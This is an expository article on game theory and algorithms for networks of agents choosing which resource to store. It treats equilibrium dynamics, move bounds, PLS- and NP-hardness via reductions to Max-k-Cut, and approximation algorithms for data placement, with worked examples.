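The result for three and four resources is a little surprising because the problem resembles graph colouring. A proper colouring gives each agent one of $k$ colours so that linked agents always differ, and deciding whether a network has one is easy for two colours but NP-hard for three or more. Equilibria do not become hard to find at the same point, since an equilibrium need not be a proper colouring. For example, if four agents are all linked to one another and store $a$, $a$, $b$ and $c$, they are in equilibrium, although their network has no proper colouring with three colours. If agents start from a proper colouring, however, no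 move creates two neighbours with the same resource, so the equilibrium they reach is also a proper colouring.

### Networks with many links

For networks in which every agent has at least $k$ neighbours, Etesami and Başar show that the least-best-response rule takes at most $n^3\min(k-1,D)$ moves. This bound stops depending on the number of resources once $k-1$ reaches $D$. With a thousand agents, eight resources and diameter 5, it is $5\times10^9$ moves. The sorted lists alone give about $4.2\times10^{10}$, so the improvement is modest, a factor of about eight.

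The cubic bound is much too high, however. A version of the same argument gives $2n$, and it needs only $k-1$ neighbours per agent.

Suppose agent $i$ has radius 3 or more and wants to replace $a$ with $b$. None of its neighbours stores $a$ or $b$, since both are too far away. Its $k-1$ or more neighbours therefore share at most $k-2$ resources, so two of them store the same one. These two are at most two steps apart, so each has a radius of at most 2. Since $b$ is at least three steps from each of them, they want to switch, and they go before $i$. Under the rule, agents with a radius of 3 or more therefore never move.

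All the moves come from radius 1 or radius 2. By the five steps above, a move can make a content agent with a smaller radius want to move only if the mover's radius is at least 3, so agents that have settled stay settled. There are at most $n$ moves from radius 1, and then at most $n$ from radius 2. The thousand agents with eight resources therefore need at most 2,000 moves, whatever the diameter.

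Below this density the guarantee weakens fast. Etesami and Başar (2015), in *Approximation Algorithm for the Binary-Preference Capacitated Selfish Replication Game*, show that the rule takes at most $n^{9k/\delta}$ moves, where $\delta$ is the smallest number of neighbours any agent has. The reason is similar. Before an agent with radius $r$ moves, all the agents within $r/3$ steps of it must store different resources, and when every agent has many neighbours, many agents are that close. So $r$ cannot exceed $9k/\delta$. The bound is polynomial if $k$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\delta$, but the exponent is large. When $k = 2\delta$ it is 18, which gives a bound of $10^{54}$ moves for a thousand agents, and Etesami and Başar's simpler bound of $n^{k-1}$ is better whenever $k$ is below 19.

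More storage can make up for missing links. An agent with several slots can be treated as several agents with one slot each, so each extra slot gives the agent's neighbours one more neighbour. Etesami and Başar ask where a network designer should add slots so that every agent's neighbours have at least $k$ slots in total. They write this as a linear program (a minimization under linear constraints, which computers solve quickly) and round the answers up to whole slots. In their example with eleven agents and five resources, the sparsest of four networks needs 15 extra slots, spread over four agents, and the densest needs 7.

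### Finding the agent that should go first

Under the least-best-response rule, an agent must know its own distances to the resources and also that no agent with a smaller radius, anywhere in the network, wants to switch. Etesami and Başar call their algorithm distributed, since each agent works out its own best response, but it still needs some way to compare radii across the network.

Agents could find the smallest radius among those that want to switch by passing messages. In each round, every agent tells its neighbours the smallest such radius it has heard of, and after $D$ rounds, where $D$ is the network's diameter, the smallest value has reached everybody. Repeating this before every move would take $D$ rounds per move, so the 3,000 moves on the network of diameter 20 would take 60,000 rounds.

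The proofs suggest a way to order the moves with fewer comparisons when there are at most four resources or every agent has at least $k-1$ neighbours. The moving radius never decreases in these cases, so the agents don't have to compare radii before each move. Agents with radius 1 can move until none of them wants to switch, then those with radius 2, and so on. The only network-wide check is whether a stage has ended, and there are at most three stages. Agents still have to take turns within a stage.

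Part of the rule is local. The proof that the mover's radius stays below $k$ compares the mover only with agents fewer than $r$ steps away, and an agent could check these without looking at the rest of the network. But the linear count of moves requires the whole network to finish each stage before the next begins.

*Distributed Self-Stabilizing Placement of Replicated Resources in Emerging Networks* (Ko and Rubenstein, 2005) presents a protocol that needs no such comparison. Nodes choose colours asynchronously, aiming for each node to be close to a copy of every resource. *New Approximation Results for Resource* measures an allocation by the largest distance from any node to any resource. By that measure, it reports, the protocol ends within a factor of 3 of the best possible value, but nobody has proved that it finishes in polynomial time.

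### Trees

The rule affects the speed of play but does little to improve the result. The three runs described earlier, on the row of six agents with three resources, all follow the rule, since every mover had the smallest radius among the agents who wanted to switch. Yet they ended at social costs of 14, 15 and 16.

A row of agents is a tree, a connected network without cycles, and on trees a different procedure always finds the optimum. Etesami and Başar pick any agent as the root and let the agents choose one at a time, in order of their distance from it. Each agent considers only those who have already chosen. It takes a resource that none of them holds or, if they hold every resource, the one whose nearest copy is farthest away. Each agent chooses once, so the procedure takes $n$ steps.

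On the six-agent row, with agent 1 as the root, the first three agents take $a$, $b$ and $c$. Agent 4 is one step from $c$, two from $b$ and three from $a$, so it takes $a$. Agents 5 and 6 then take $b$ and $c$. The result, $(a,b,c,a,b,c)$, has the optimal cost of 14.

An agent has the lowest possible cost when its $k-1$ nearest other agents store the $k-1$ resources it lacks, one each. Etesami and Başar prove by induction that the procedure achieves this for every agent on every tree. Each newcomer is a leaf of the tree built so far, and no agent already placed is farther from the root. This order means that whenever the newcomer is among the nearest agents that some earlier agent relies on, the others in that group are also among the newcomer's own nearest agents. The newcomer picks a resource that none of its nearest agents has, so the group still contains no duplicates.

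If all agents can have their lowest conceivable costs at the same time, as they can on a tree, then the lowest social cost is the sum of those individual minimums. Every optimal allocation therefore gives each agent its minimum cost, so no agent can gain by switching and the allocation is an equilibrium.

The converse is false, as the costs of 15 and 16 on the row of six agents show. Selfish play can stop there because each agent has to respond to copies that others have already placed. The procedure avoids this by fixing the order in advance and letting agents ignore everyone who has not yet chosen.

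The argument also requires a network without cycles. On a ring of four agents with three resources, each agent's cost is at least 2, which it reaches when its two neighbours store the two resources it lacks. For every agent to reach this minimum, any two agents within two steps of each other would have to store different resources. All four agents on this ring are within two steps of one another, so they would need four different resources. With only three, the lowest social cost is 10 instead of 8.

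## How many moves may be needed in general

The bounds so far assume short distances, few resources, many links or a prescribed order of moves. Without such assumptions, the number of moves is bounded only by the number of sorted radius lists and the number $k^n$ of allocations, both of which can grow exponentially with $n$. Nobody knows whether play can last that long. Most of the evidence comes from a connection between this game and the problem of cutting a graph into parts.

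### Problems with many small improvements

A local search problem consists of candidate solutions, a value for each, and a rule for which solutions are neighbours. The task is to find a local optimum, a solution with no better neighbour. A problem belongs to PLS (polynomial local search) if polynomial-time algorithms can produce a starting solution, compute the value of any solution, and either find a better neighbour of a given solution or confirm that it has none.

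The resource game belongs to PLS because the sorted list of radii can serve as the value. Two allocations are neighbours if they differ in what one agent stores, so an allocation has only $n(k-1)$ neighbours and each improvement is quick to find. A run can therefore be slow only if it needs many improvements.

One PLS problem reduces to another if fast procedures can turn every instance of the first into an instance of the second, and any local optimum of the resulting instance back into a local optimum of the original. A problem is PLS-hard if every problem in PLS reduces to it, and PLS-complete if it also belongs to PLS. As Scheder and Tantow (2025) recount in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced PLS and proved that a problem about logic circuits is PLS-complete. Given a circuit with $n$ input bits and $m$ output bits, the task is to find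 an input whose output, read as a binary number, cannot be raised by flipping a single input bit. A fast method for any PLS-complete problem would solve every problem in PLS quickly, but nobody has found one.

If every run of the game ended within a polynomial number of moves, best-response play would be a fast method for finding an equilibrium. So if finding an equilibrium is PLS-hard, some runs must be longer than any polynomial in $n$, unless every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time. Long runs don't imply that finding an equilibrium is hard, because some other method could find one quickly.

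### Cutting a graph into $k$ parts

The Max-$k$-Cut problem is to split the vertices of a graph with weighted edges into $k$ parts so that the total weight of the edges between different parts, called the weight of the cut, is as large as possible. A split is flip-optimal if moving a single vertex to another part never increases this weight.

If all edges have weight 1, every improving flip adds at least 1 to the total, so there cannot be more flips than edges. With unequal weights, a flip may add only a tiny fraction of the total. Finding a flip-optimal split into two parts is PLS-complete even if no vertex has more than five edges, according to *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023), and on some graphs repeated flipping takes exponentially long.

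*A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (2026) notes that two-part Max-Cut has the "all-exp property" even on graphs with at most four edges per vertex. This means that some instances have a starting split from which every sequence of improving flips to a local optimum is exponentially long.

### Equilibria as flip-optimal splits

*Optimal Versus Nash Equilibrium Computation for Networked Resource Allocation* (Etesami, 2014) turns the resource game into a case of Max-$k$-Cut. The construction assumes that no two pairs of agents are equally far apart. It joins every two agents by an edge, with weight 1 for the farthest pair, 2 for the next farthest, then 4, 8 and so on, up to $2^{n(n-1)/2-1}$ for the closest pair. Agents who store the same resource form one part of the split. Etesami proves that an allocation is an equilibrium exactly when this split is flip-optimal.

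For the proof, suppose agent $v$ stores $a$ and considers switching to $b$. Let $W_a$ be the total weight of the edges from $v$ to the other holders of $a$, and $W_b$ the total weight of the edges from $v$ to the holders of $b$. The switch separates $v$ from the holders of $a$ and puts it in the same part as the holders of $b$, so the weight of the cut changes by

$$W_a-W_b.$$

Each power of two is larger than the sum of all smaller ones, since $2^i>2^{i-1}+\dots+2+1$. So the larger of $W_a$ and $W_b$ is the one that contains the heaviest edge, which leads to the nearest agent. Hence $W_a>W_b$ exactly when the nearest other holder of $a$ is closer than the nearest holder of $b$, which is also when $v$ gains by switching. If nobody stores $b$, then $W_b=0$, and $v$ gains as long as some other agent stores $a$. An agent therefore has a selfish move exactly when the corresponding flip raises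 the weight of the cut.

The proof shows more than the theorem states. It matches every selfish move with an improving flip, so the runs of the game and of the flipping procedure correspond move for move.

Four agents on a road are enough to check this. Put $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7. The six distances are all different:

| Pair | $AB$ | $BC$ | $AC$ | $CD$ | $BD$ | $AD$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
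| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Weight | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

There are eight ways to split the agents between two resources. The last column of the next table lists the agents who gain by switching, based on distances alone, and the weight of the cut after each such switch.

| Split | Weight of the cut | Who gains by switching (new weight) |
|---|---|---|
| $ABCD$ together | 0 | $A$ (41), $B$ (50), $C$ (28), $D$ (7) |
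| $ABC$ and $D$ | 7 | $A$ (46), $B$ (53), $C$ (27) |
| $AB$ and $CD$ | 27 | $A$ (50), $B$ (41), $D$ (28) |
| $ABD$ and $C$ | 28 | $A$ (53), $B$ (46) |
| $BCD$ and $A$ | 41 | $C$ (53), $D$ (46) |
| $AD$ and $BC$ | 46 | $C$ (50) |
| $ACD$ and $B$ | 50 | $D$ (53) |
| $AC$ and $BD$ | 53 | nobody |

Every listed switch raises the cut's weight, and every unlisted switch would lower it. The smallest increase comes from $D$'s switch in the third row. The nearest agent holding the same resource as $D$ is $C$, 4 away, and the nearest holder of the other resource is $B$, 6 away, so $D$ gains by switching. The cut gains the edge $CD$, of weight 4, and loses $BD$ and $AD$, of weights 2 and 1, so its weight rises from 27 to 28. If these edge weights had been 4, 3 and 2, the switch would have lowered the cut's weight even though $D$ gained.

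With three resources, an allocation that uses all of them has exactly one pair of agents storing the same resource, and the weight of the cut is 63 minus the weight of that pair. The maximum is 62, when $A$ and $D$ store the same resource. This is also the only equilibrium, because $A$ and $D$ are the only two agents who are each farthest from the other.

### Two resources at unequal distances

The table also contains a run of six moves. All four agents start by storing the same resource, and then $D$, $C$, $D$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ switch in turn. The weight of the cut starts at 0 and rises to 7, 27, 28, 46, 50 and 53. On a network of plain links, four agents with two resources need at most three moves.

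Six is the maximum for four agents, and the reason gives a bound for any number. With two resources, an agent is content exactly when its nearest neighbour stores the other resource. Once it has moved, it moves again only after that neighbour has moved. Here $A$ and $B$ are each other's nearest neighbours, so at most one of them moves, and only once. The nearest neighbour of $C$ is $B$, so $C$ moves at most twice, and the nearest neighbour of $D$ is $C$, so $D$ moves at most three times. For $n$ agents the same argument gives at most

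$$1+2+\dots+(n-1)=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

moves, whatever the distances. Placing each further agent twice as far from the last one as the previous gap gives a run that reaches this bound.

So the game is easy with two resources, although Max-Cut with two parts and arbitrary weights is PLS-complete. Because the weights here are powers of two, several light edges can never together outweigh a heavy one, which can happen in the general problem.

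### Pairs at equal distances

On a network of plain links, many pairs of agents are equally far apart. Etesami suggests giving equal weights to equal distances and using powers of $n$ instead of powers of two. He states that the equivalence still holds, but it holds in only one direction.

A selfish move still raises the weight of the cut, because an agent has fewer than $n$ neighbours and even $n-1$ edges of one weight add up to less than a single edge of the next larger weight. Every flip-optimal split is therefore still an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be flip-optimal. Suppose four agents are all at distance 1 from one another and store $a$, $a$, $a$ and $b$. No agent can gain by switching, because each already finds the other resource at distance 1. But the cut contains three edges, and switching one agent from $a$ to $b$ would give it four.

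With ties, the agents stop sooner than the flipping procedure would. A method that finds flip-optimal splits would still find equilibria, and an upper bound on the number of flips would still limit the number of selfish moves. A lower bound on flips would not apply to selfish moves, since a long sequence of flips may include some that no agent would make.

### Only the order of the distances matters

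The weights depend on the ranking of the pairs, not on the distances themselves. Two distance tables that rank the pairs in the same order therefore have the same equilibria, as Etesami points out, and they also allow the same selfish moves.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had shown that it is enough to know even less, namely how each agent ranks the others from nearest to farthest. They proved that a collection of such rankings comes from some symmetric table of distances exactly when it contains no ring of three or more agents in which everyone is closer to the agent before than to the agent after. Around such a ring, each distance would have to be smaller than the next, all the way back to the start, which is impossible. The three agents on the one-way ring who never settle have rankings of this kind.

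The equilibria depend only on the order of the distances, so they stay the same if we replace the distances with values between 1 and 2. We give the $r$-th closest pair the distance $1+r/M$, where $M=n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs, and keep tied pairs equal. The new distances satisfy the triangle inequality, because any two of them add up to at least 2 and none exceeds 2.

The rescaling does change the costs a great deal, however. In any allocation that contains all $k$ resources, each agent now has a cost between 1 and 2 for each of the $k-1$ resources it lacks. The social cost lies between $n(k-1)$ and $2n(k-1)$, so every such allocation is within a factor 2 of the optimum, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Before the rescaling, the equilibrium for the four agents on the road with two resources has the optimal social cost of 8. The worst allocation that contains both resources, in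 which $D$ holds one and the other three agents hold the other, has social cost 21, about 2.6 times as much. After the rescaling, the two social costs are about 5.3 and 7.2, a ratio of 1.34.

The number 2 can be replaced by one closer to 1. Squeezing the distances into the range from 1 to 1.01 puts every allocation with all resources within one percent of the optimum. If finding an equilibrium is hard for arbitrary distances, it is just as hard on these networks. So even if an equilibrium is hard to reach, the social cost along the way need not be high.

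### Is finding an equilibrium PLS-hard?

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that equilibria are hard to find in undirected networks where each agent wants some set of resources equally. A revised version of their paper, Kanoulas (2010), which cites work from as late as 2017, still calls this a conjecture. Etesami presents the theorem, which covers the case where all agents want all resources, as a first step towards a proof. Flip-optimal splits are PLS-hard to find for arbitrary weights, which Etesami thinks strongly suggests that equilibria are hard to find too.

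The suggestion is far from a proof, because the theorem shows only that the game is a special case of a hard problem. Special cases can be easy, as the game with two resources is. A proof would have to translate some PLS-complete problem into a graph with the weights $1,2,4,\dots$, each used once. Etesami lists this as an open problem at the end of the paper.

Similar restrictions make some problems easy but leave others hard. Scheder and Tantow studied problems whose weights are distinct powers of two. They note that two-part Max-Cut is easy with such weights, as is weighted Max-2-SAT, where each clause has two literals and the aim is to satisfy clauses of the greatest total weight. With four literals per clause, they proved that even finding an assignment that cannot be improved by changing one variable is PLS-complete. With three, their proof requires a local search that can change two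 variables at a time.

The easy cases can all be explained by a greedy method that goes through the demands from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one that is compatible with those already kept. This method is fast if compatibility is quick to check. For a split into $k$ parts, checking compatibility means deciding whether a graph has a proper colouring with $k$ colours, which is easy for two colours but NP-hard for more. The known reason for the game to be easy therefore doesn't apply when $k\geq 3$, but this doesn't show that the game is hard.

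Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues (2019), in *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games*, studied a different restriction of Max-Cut, in which each vertex has a weight and the weight of an edge is the product of the weights at its two ends. They proved that finding a flip-optimal split remains PLS-complete. The hardness of ordinary Max-Cut was not enough to prove this, so they built a new reduction from the circuit problem. A proof for the resource game may well need a similar effort.

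Some versions of the game are already out of reach of the conjecture. On plain links with equal need, the least-best-response rule finds an equilibrium within $n^{k-1}$ moves, and within $2n$ moves for three resources. So for any fixed $k$, finding an equilibrium there cannot be PLS-hard unless every problem in PLS is easy. The conjecture remains plausible in three settings:

- The distances between agents are arbitrary and $k\geq 3$.
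- The agents want different sets of resources.
- The links are plain, but the number of resources grows with the number of agents.

A hardness proof for arbitrary distances would not automatically cover plain links. With plain links, two agents can be far apart only if other nodes lie between them, and those nodes are also agents that store resources.

The conjecture was apparently still open in late 2026, and nobody seems to have found a family of instances on which best-response play takes more than polynomially many moves. In congestion games, however, where a resource costs more as more players use it, Scheder and Tantow proved that runs can be exponentially long. For the resource game with three or more resources, the upper bounds are exponential, far above the longest runs anyone has found.

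### The first equilibrium in dictionary order

Etesami proved that a related problem, finding one particular equilibrium, is NP-hard for three or more resources. This equilibrium is the top allocation in a ranking that compares any two allocations at the closest pair of agents that only one of them separates. The allocation that separates the pair ranks higher. The top allocation has the heaviest cut, so no flip can improve it and it is an equilibrium.

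The proof uses the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary graph has a proper colouring with $k$ colours. Each vertex becomes an agent, and every linked pair is closer than every unlinked pair. If a proper colouring exists, the first allocation separates every linked pair, because nothing can make up for failing to separate one. Otherwise, no allocation separates them all. A fast method for finding the first equilibrium would therefore also solve the colouring problem quickly.

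The greedy method finds this equilibrium, although slowly. It goes through the pairs from the closest to the farthest, and keeps a pair if $k$ colours are enough to separate it and all the pairs kept so far. On the road with two resources, it keeps $AB$ and $BC$, then rejects $AC$ because three mutually separated agents would need three resources. It then keeps $CD$, rejects $BD$ for the same reason, and keeps $AD$. The kept pairs have total weight $32+16+4+1=53$, and separating them puts $A$ and $C$ on one resource and $B$ and $D$ on the other.

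There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and each colouring check takes $O(n2^n)$ steps, so the method takes $O(n^3 2^n)$ steps. For thirty agents this is roughly $3\times 10^{13}$ steps, whatever the number of resources. Thirty agents with eight resources have about $10^{27}$ possible allocations.

The hardness of this problem does not extend to finding an arbitrary equilibrium. Two close agents may hold the same resource in equilibrium if neither can improve by switching alone, so finding an equilibrium does not necessarily answer the colouring question.

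### Searching for an equilibrium directly

Without a fast method that provably works, one can still search in a more informed way than by letting agents move in turn. Etesami writes the problem as the minimization of

$$g(X)=\sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,\bigl(x_i^{1}x_j^{1}+\dots+x_i^{k}x_j^{k}\bigr),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight of the pair $i,j$, and $x_i^{\ell}$ is 1 if agent $i$ stores resource $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total weight of the pairs that store the same resource, so lowering it by some amount raises the cut by the same amount. Now let the $x_i^{\ell}$ be fractions that add up to 1 for each agent. Etesami proved that the equilibria are exactly the local minima of $g$ in which every fraction is 0 or 1.

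This allows a search that changes the choices of many agents at once. The method, a form of projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Start from an allocation that a quick greedy procedure produces.
2. Shift the fractions of all agents together in a direction that lowers $g$, while keeping them valid. Repeat until no such direction remains.
3. Let each agent draw one resource at random, with its fractions as the probabilities. Because the agents draw independently, the expected value of $g$ stays the same.
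4. Stop if the result is an equilibrium. Otherwise return to step 2 from this allocation.

The expected running time is finite, but Etesami has no bound on it. An experiment used ten agents, two to nine resources and ten random sets of distances. The table shows the total number of descent steps until the method found an equilibrium.

| Resources | Average steps | Most steps in one instance | Possible allocations |
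|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 22.1 | 54 | 59,049 |
| 4 | 64.1 | 158 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 114.3 | 256 | 9,765,625 |
| 6 | 193.2 | 525 | 60,466,176 |
| 7 | 159.8 | 544 | 282,475,249 |
| 8 | 97.1 | 188 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 9 | 58.8 | 89 | 3,486,784,401 |

The numbers peak at six and seven resources, although Etesami writes that they peak at five and six. The reported average of 193.2 for six resources also looks slightly too low. The ten individual results average 208, and leaving one of them out of the sum would give 193.2.

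Checking all 60 million allocations is a weak benchmark for the method's 200 descent steps. Ordinary best-response play would be a better one, but the experiment does not include it. With ten agents and two resources, such play ends after at most 45 moves whatever the distances. A move also takes much less computation than a descent step, since an agent only compares $k$ distances, while a descent step updates $nk$ fractions and involves matrix calculations. Ten agents are too few to show how the method scales.

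Etesami's other algorithm alternates between two linear programs until the allocation stops changing. If the result is not an equilibrium, one dissatisfied agent makes its best response and the alternation resumes. The algorithm always reaches an equilibrium, but again with no bound on how long this takes.

Ahmadyan, Etesami and Poor (2016) proposed a randomized method for large networks in *A random tree search algorithm for Nash equilibrium*. It explores the space of allocations with a random tree and uses a score function to steer the search towards equilibria. The evidence for its efficiency comes from experiments.

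## The socially optimal allocation and a one-round approximation

The benchmark for an equilibrium is the optimal allocation, which a planner would choose if it could tell every agent what to store. On a tree, the planner can give every agent its lowest possible cost at the same time. On other networks this can be impossible, as it is on the ring of four agents with three resources, and the planner has to decide which agents will have higher costs. How hard that decision is depends mainly on the number of resources.

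### Two resources

With two resources, $a$ and $b$, the wishes never clash. Etesami gives this method:

1. List all pairs of agents from the closest to the farthest.
2. Take the first pair in which at least one agent has no resource yet. If neither has one, give $a$ to one and $b$ to the other. If one already has a resource, give the other agent the opposite one.
3. Repeat step 2 until every agent has a resource.

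An agent receives its resource when the first pair that contains it comes up, and the other agent in that pair is a nearest neighbour. That neighbour stores the other resource, so the agent's cost is the distance to its nearest neighbour, and no allocation can give it a lower cost. Sorting the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs takes $O(n^2\log n)$ steps, and the remaining work takes fewer.

On the road with agents $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7, the pair $AB$ comes first, so $A$ gets $a$ and $B$ gets $b$. The pair $BC$ comes next, so $C$ gets $a$, and then $CD$, so $D$ gets $b$. The agents' costs are 1, 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 8.

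The planner could also let the agents choose for themselves. They reach an equilibrium within $n(n-1)/2$ moves, whatever the distances. At an equilibrium each agent has a nearest neighbour with the other resource, so every equilibrium is also socially optimal.

### Three or more resources

Finding an optimal allocation is NP-hard when there are three or more resources. Etesami proves this by reducing unweighted Max-$k$-Cut to the resource-allocation problem.

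Given a graph with $v$ vertices and $m$ edges, the construction has one agent for each vertex and one for each edge. Any two vertex agents are at distance 1. An edge agent is at distance 1 from the two vertex agents it joins and at distance 2 from everyone else. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality because none exceeds 2 and any detour through a third agent has length at least 2.

- A vertex agent pays at least $k-1$, because every resource it lacks is at least one step away.
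- An edge agent has only two agents at distance 1. If they store different resources, it pays at least $1+1+2(k-3)=2k-4$. If they store the same one, it pays at least $1+2(k-2)=2k-3$.

Let $c$ be the number of edges whose two ends store different resources. The social cost is then at least

$$(k-1)v+(2k-3)m-c.$$

The planner can reach this value for any split that uses all $k$ resources among the vertex agents, by giving each edge agent a resource that neither of its ends has. Only $c$ depends on the allocation, so the social cost is lowest when the cut is largest. For example, with three resources and four vertices that are all linked to one another, no split cuts more than five of the six edges, so the optimal social cost for the ten agents is $8+18-5=21$.

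The construction also works on an unweighted network if we link exactly the pairs at distance 1. Two edge agents whose edges share no vertex are then three steps apart instead of two. Longer distances cannot lower anyone's cost, and the allocation just described does not use the distances between edge agents, so the optimum stays the same. With three resources on an unweighted network, the least-best-response rule therefore reaches an equilibrium in at most $2n$ moves, whereas finding the optimum is NP-hard.

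Even coming very close to the optimum is hard. Etesami uses an earlier result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than a fraction $1-\frac{1}{34k}$ of the largest cut. Splitting the vertices at random separates the ends of an edge with probability $1-1/k$, so the largest cut contains at least $(1-1/k)m$ edges. If $m\geq v$, the optimal social cost in the construction is therefore at most $3k$ times the size of the largest cut. An allocation that exceeds the optimal cost by a fraction $\varepsilon$ then gives a cut that falls short of the largest by a fraction of at most $3k\varepsilon$. Setting $3k\varepsilon=\frac{1}{34k}$ gives the limit: no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor better than

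$$1+\frac{1}{102k^2}$$

unless P = NP. For three resources this is about 1.001, which would leave room for methods that are nearly perfect.

*Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut* (Ni, 2026) narrows that room a little. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some split into three parts cuts almost 29/30 of the edges from graphs in which no such split cuts much more than 9/10. Replacing each vertex with many copies, and joining every copy of a vertex to every copy of its neighbours, leaves these fractions unchanged and makes the number of vertices negligible compared with the number of edges. In Etesami's construction, the social cost per edge is then about $3-\frac{29}{30}$ in the first case and at least about $3-\frac{9}{10}$ in the second. The ratio of these costs is 63/61, so for three resources no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation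 factor below about 1.03 unless P = NP.

### Unequal demand

If agents need resources at different rates, the optimum is NP-hard to find even with two resources. Etesami reuses the network of vertex agents and edge agents to encode the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. Vertex agents need $a$ and $b$ at rates 3/5 and 2/5, and edge agents need them at rates 3/4 and 1/4.

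In an optimal allocation both resources occur among the vertex agents, and all edge agents store $a$. A vertex agent has cost 2/5 if it stores $a$ and 3/5 if it stores $b$, so each additional copy of $b$ adds 1/5 to the total cost. An edge agent has cost 1/4 if at least one of its ends stores $b$ and 1/2 if neither does, so covering another edge reduces the total by 1/4. Since 1/4 is greater than 1/5, adding a copy of $b$ to cover an uncovered edge always lowers the total cost. The vertex agents that store $b$ in an optimal allocation therefore form a minimum vertex cover.

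On a triangle, placing $b$ at two vertices touches all three edges and gives a social cost of 2.35, only slightly below the 2.40 from a single copy, which leaves one edge untouched. Yet in this setting, with two resources and unequal demand on an undirected network, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues can compute an equilibrium in polynomial time.

Research on approximating the optimum under unequal demand goes back to 2001, when Baev and Rajaraman introduced the planner's version as the data placement problem and gave a method guaranteed to come within a factor of 20.5 of the optimum. In this literature, storing a copy may also carry a fixed cost. Baev, Rajaraman and Swamy lowered the factor to 10 in *Approximation Algorithms for Data Placement Problems*. Their method solves an easier problem in which agents may store fractions of resources, then rounds the fractions to halves and the halves to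 whole copies, without exceeding anyone's storage.

*Improved Approximation Algorithms for Matroid and Knapsack Median Problems and Applications* (Swamy, 2013) gives an approximation ratio of 8 by treating data placement as a special case of a problem about where to open facilities. *Constant Approximation for k-Median and k-Means with Outliers via Iterative Rounding* (Krishnaswamy, Li and Sandeep, 2017) improves the ratio to 7.081 when there are no storage costs, as in the resource game.

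The best factor now is $1+2e$, about 6.44, which Etesami (2026) proved in November in *An Improved (1+2e)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric Data Placement*. The result includes storage costs. The method again starts from the cheapest fractional allocation, which costs no more than the optimum. It calculates an agent's cost for a resource by adding up, over each step of distance, the fraction of a copy that is still missing. If half a copy is one step away and the other half is three steps away, a whole copy is missing over the first step and half a copy over the next two, so the cost is $1+\frac12\cdot 2=2$.

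The rounding works at a series of distance scales, each roughly $e$ times the one before. At each scale, the method divides the network into non-overlapping clusters for each resource, choosing the clusters that hold the most of that resource first. It then links overlapping clusters at neighbouring scales to form a flow network in which the agents' storage limits are capacities. When all capacities are whole numbers, there is a minimum-cost flow in whole units, and each unit corresponds to one stored copy. A unit that passes through a cluster guarantees a copy nearby, though it may be somewhat farther away than in the fractional allocation. The extra distance adds at most $2e$ times the fractional access cost.

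### Each agent chooses once

With equal demand, a much simpler procedure does better. Baev and Rajaraman had asked whether a simple greedy method could come with a good guarantee. Etesami's greedy algorithm gives a factor of 3 whenever every agent needs all resources equally and the distances satisfy the triangle inequality:

1. Start with no agent storing anything.
2. Pick any agent that has not yet chosen.
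3. Let it store the resource whose nearest copy, among those already placed, is farthest away. A resource that nobody stores yet counts as infinitely far. Break ties in any way.
4. Repeat from step 2 until every agent has chosen.

An agent's best response is to store the farthest resource, so the algorithm is one round of best responses starting from an empty network. The procedure for trees follows the same rule but has agents choose in a specific order, and that order makes its result optimal.

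The difference appears on the six-agent row with three resources when the agents choose in the bad order 1, 2, 6, 5, 4, 3.

| Turn | Distances to nearest $a$, $b$, $c$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | none placed | $a$ |
| Agent 2 | 1, missing, missing | $b$ |
| Agent 6 | 5, 4, missing | $c$ |
| Agent 5 | 4, 3, 1 | $a$ |
| Agent 4 | 1, 2, 2 | $c$ (tie) |
| Agent 3 | 2, 1, 1 | $a$ |

The result is $(a,b,a,c,a,c)$, with access costs 4, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The social cost is 21, which is 1.5 times the optimal 14 and higher than that of any equilibrium on this row. The allocation is not an equilibrium, because agent 6 chose when only two other agents had a resource and would now gain by switching to $b$, whose nearest copy is four steps away. If agent 6 switches to $b$ and agent 1 then switches to $c$, play stops at an equilibrium with social cost 15.

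### Why no agent pays more than three times its minimum

The proof compares each agent's cost with the least it could pay in any allocation. Fix an agent $i$ and list all agents by their distance from $i$, beginning with $i$ itself. Go down the list until an agent stores a resource that someone earlier in the list also stores. Call the distance from $i$ to this agent $s$, and let $q$ be the number of agents before it, so these $q$ agents all store different resources. (If there is no such agent, everyone stores a different resource and $i$ already pays its minimum.)

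Every resource then has a copy within distance $3s$ of $i$. Suppose resource $x$ did not.

- The two agents with the same resource are both within $s$ of $i$, so they are at most $2s$ apart. Call the one that chose later $u$.
- When $u$ chose, either nobody stored $x$ or every copy of it was more than $3s$ from $i$. Since $u$ is within $s$ of $i$, any such copy was more than $2s$ from $u$.
- So $x$ was farther from $u$ than the resource $u$ took, whose nearest copy was at most $2s$ away. The rule would have made $u$ take $x$, or another resource at least as far away.

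Now write $L$ for the sum of the distances from $i$ to the other $q-1$ agents at the top of the list. They supply $q-1$ resources at a total cost of $L$, and the remaining $k-q$ resources cost at most $3s$ each. Hence

$$C_i\leq L+3s(k-q).$$

In any allocation, the $q-1$ agents nearest to agent $i$ can supply at most $q-1$ resources, and all the others are at least $s$ away. So agent $i$'s cost is at least $L+s(k-q)$, and under the greedy algorithm it is at most three times that.

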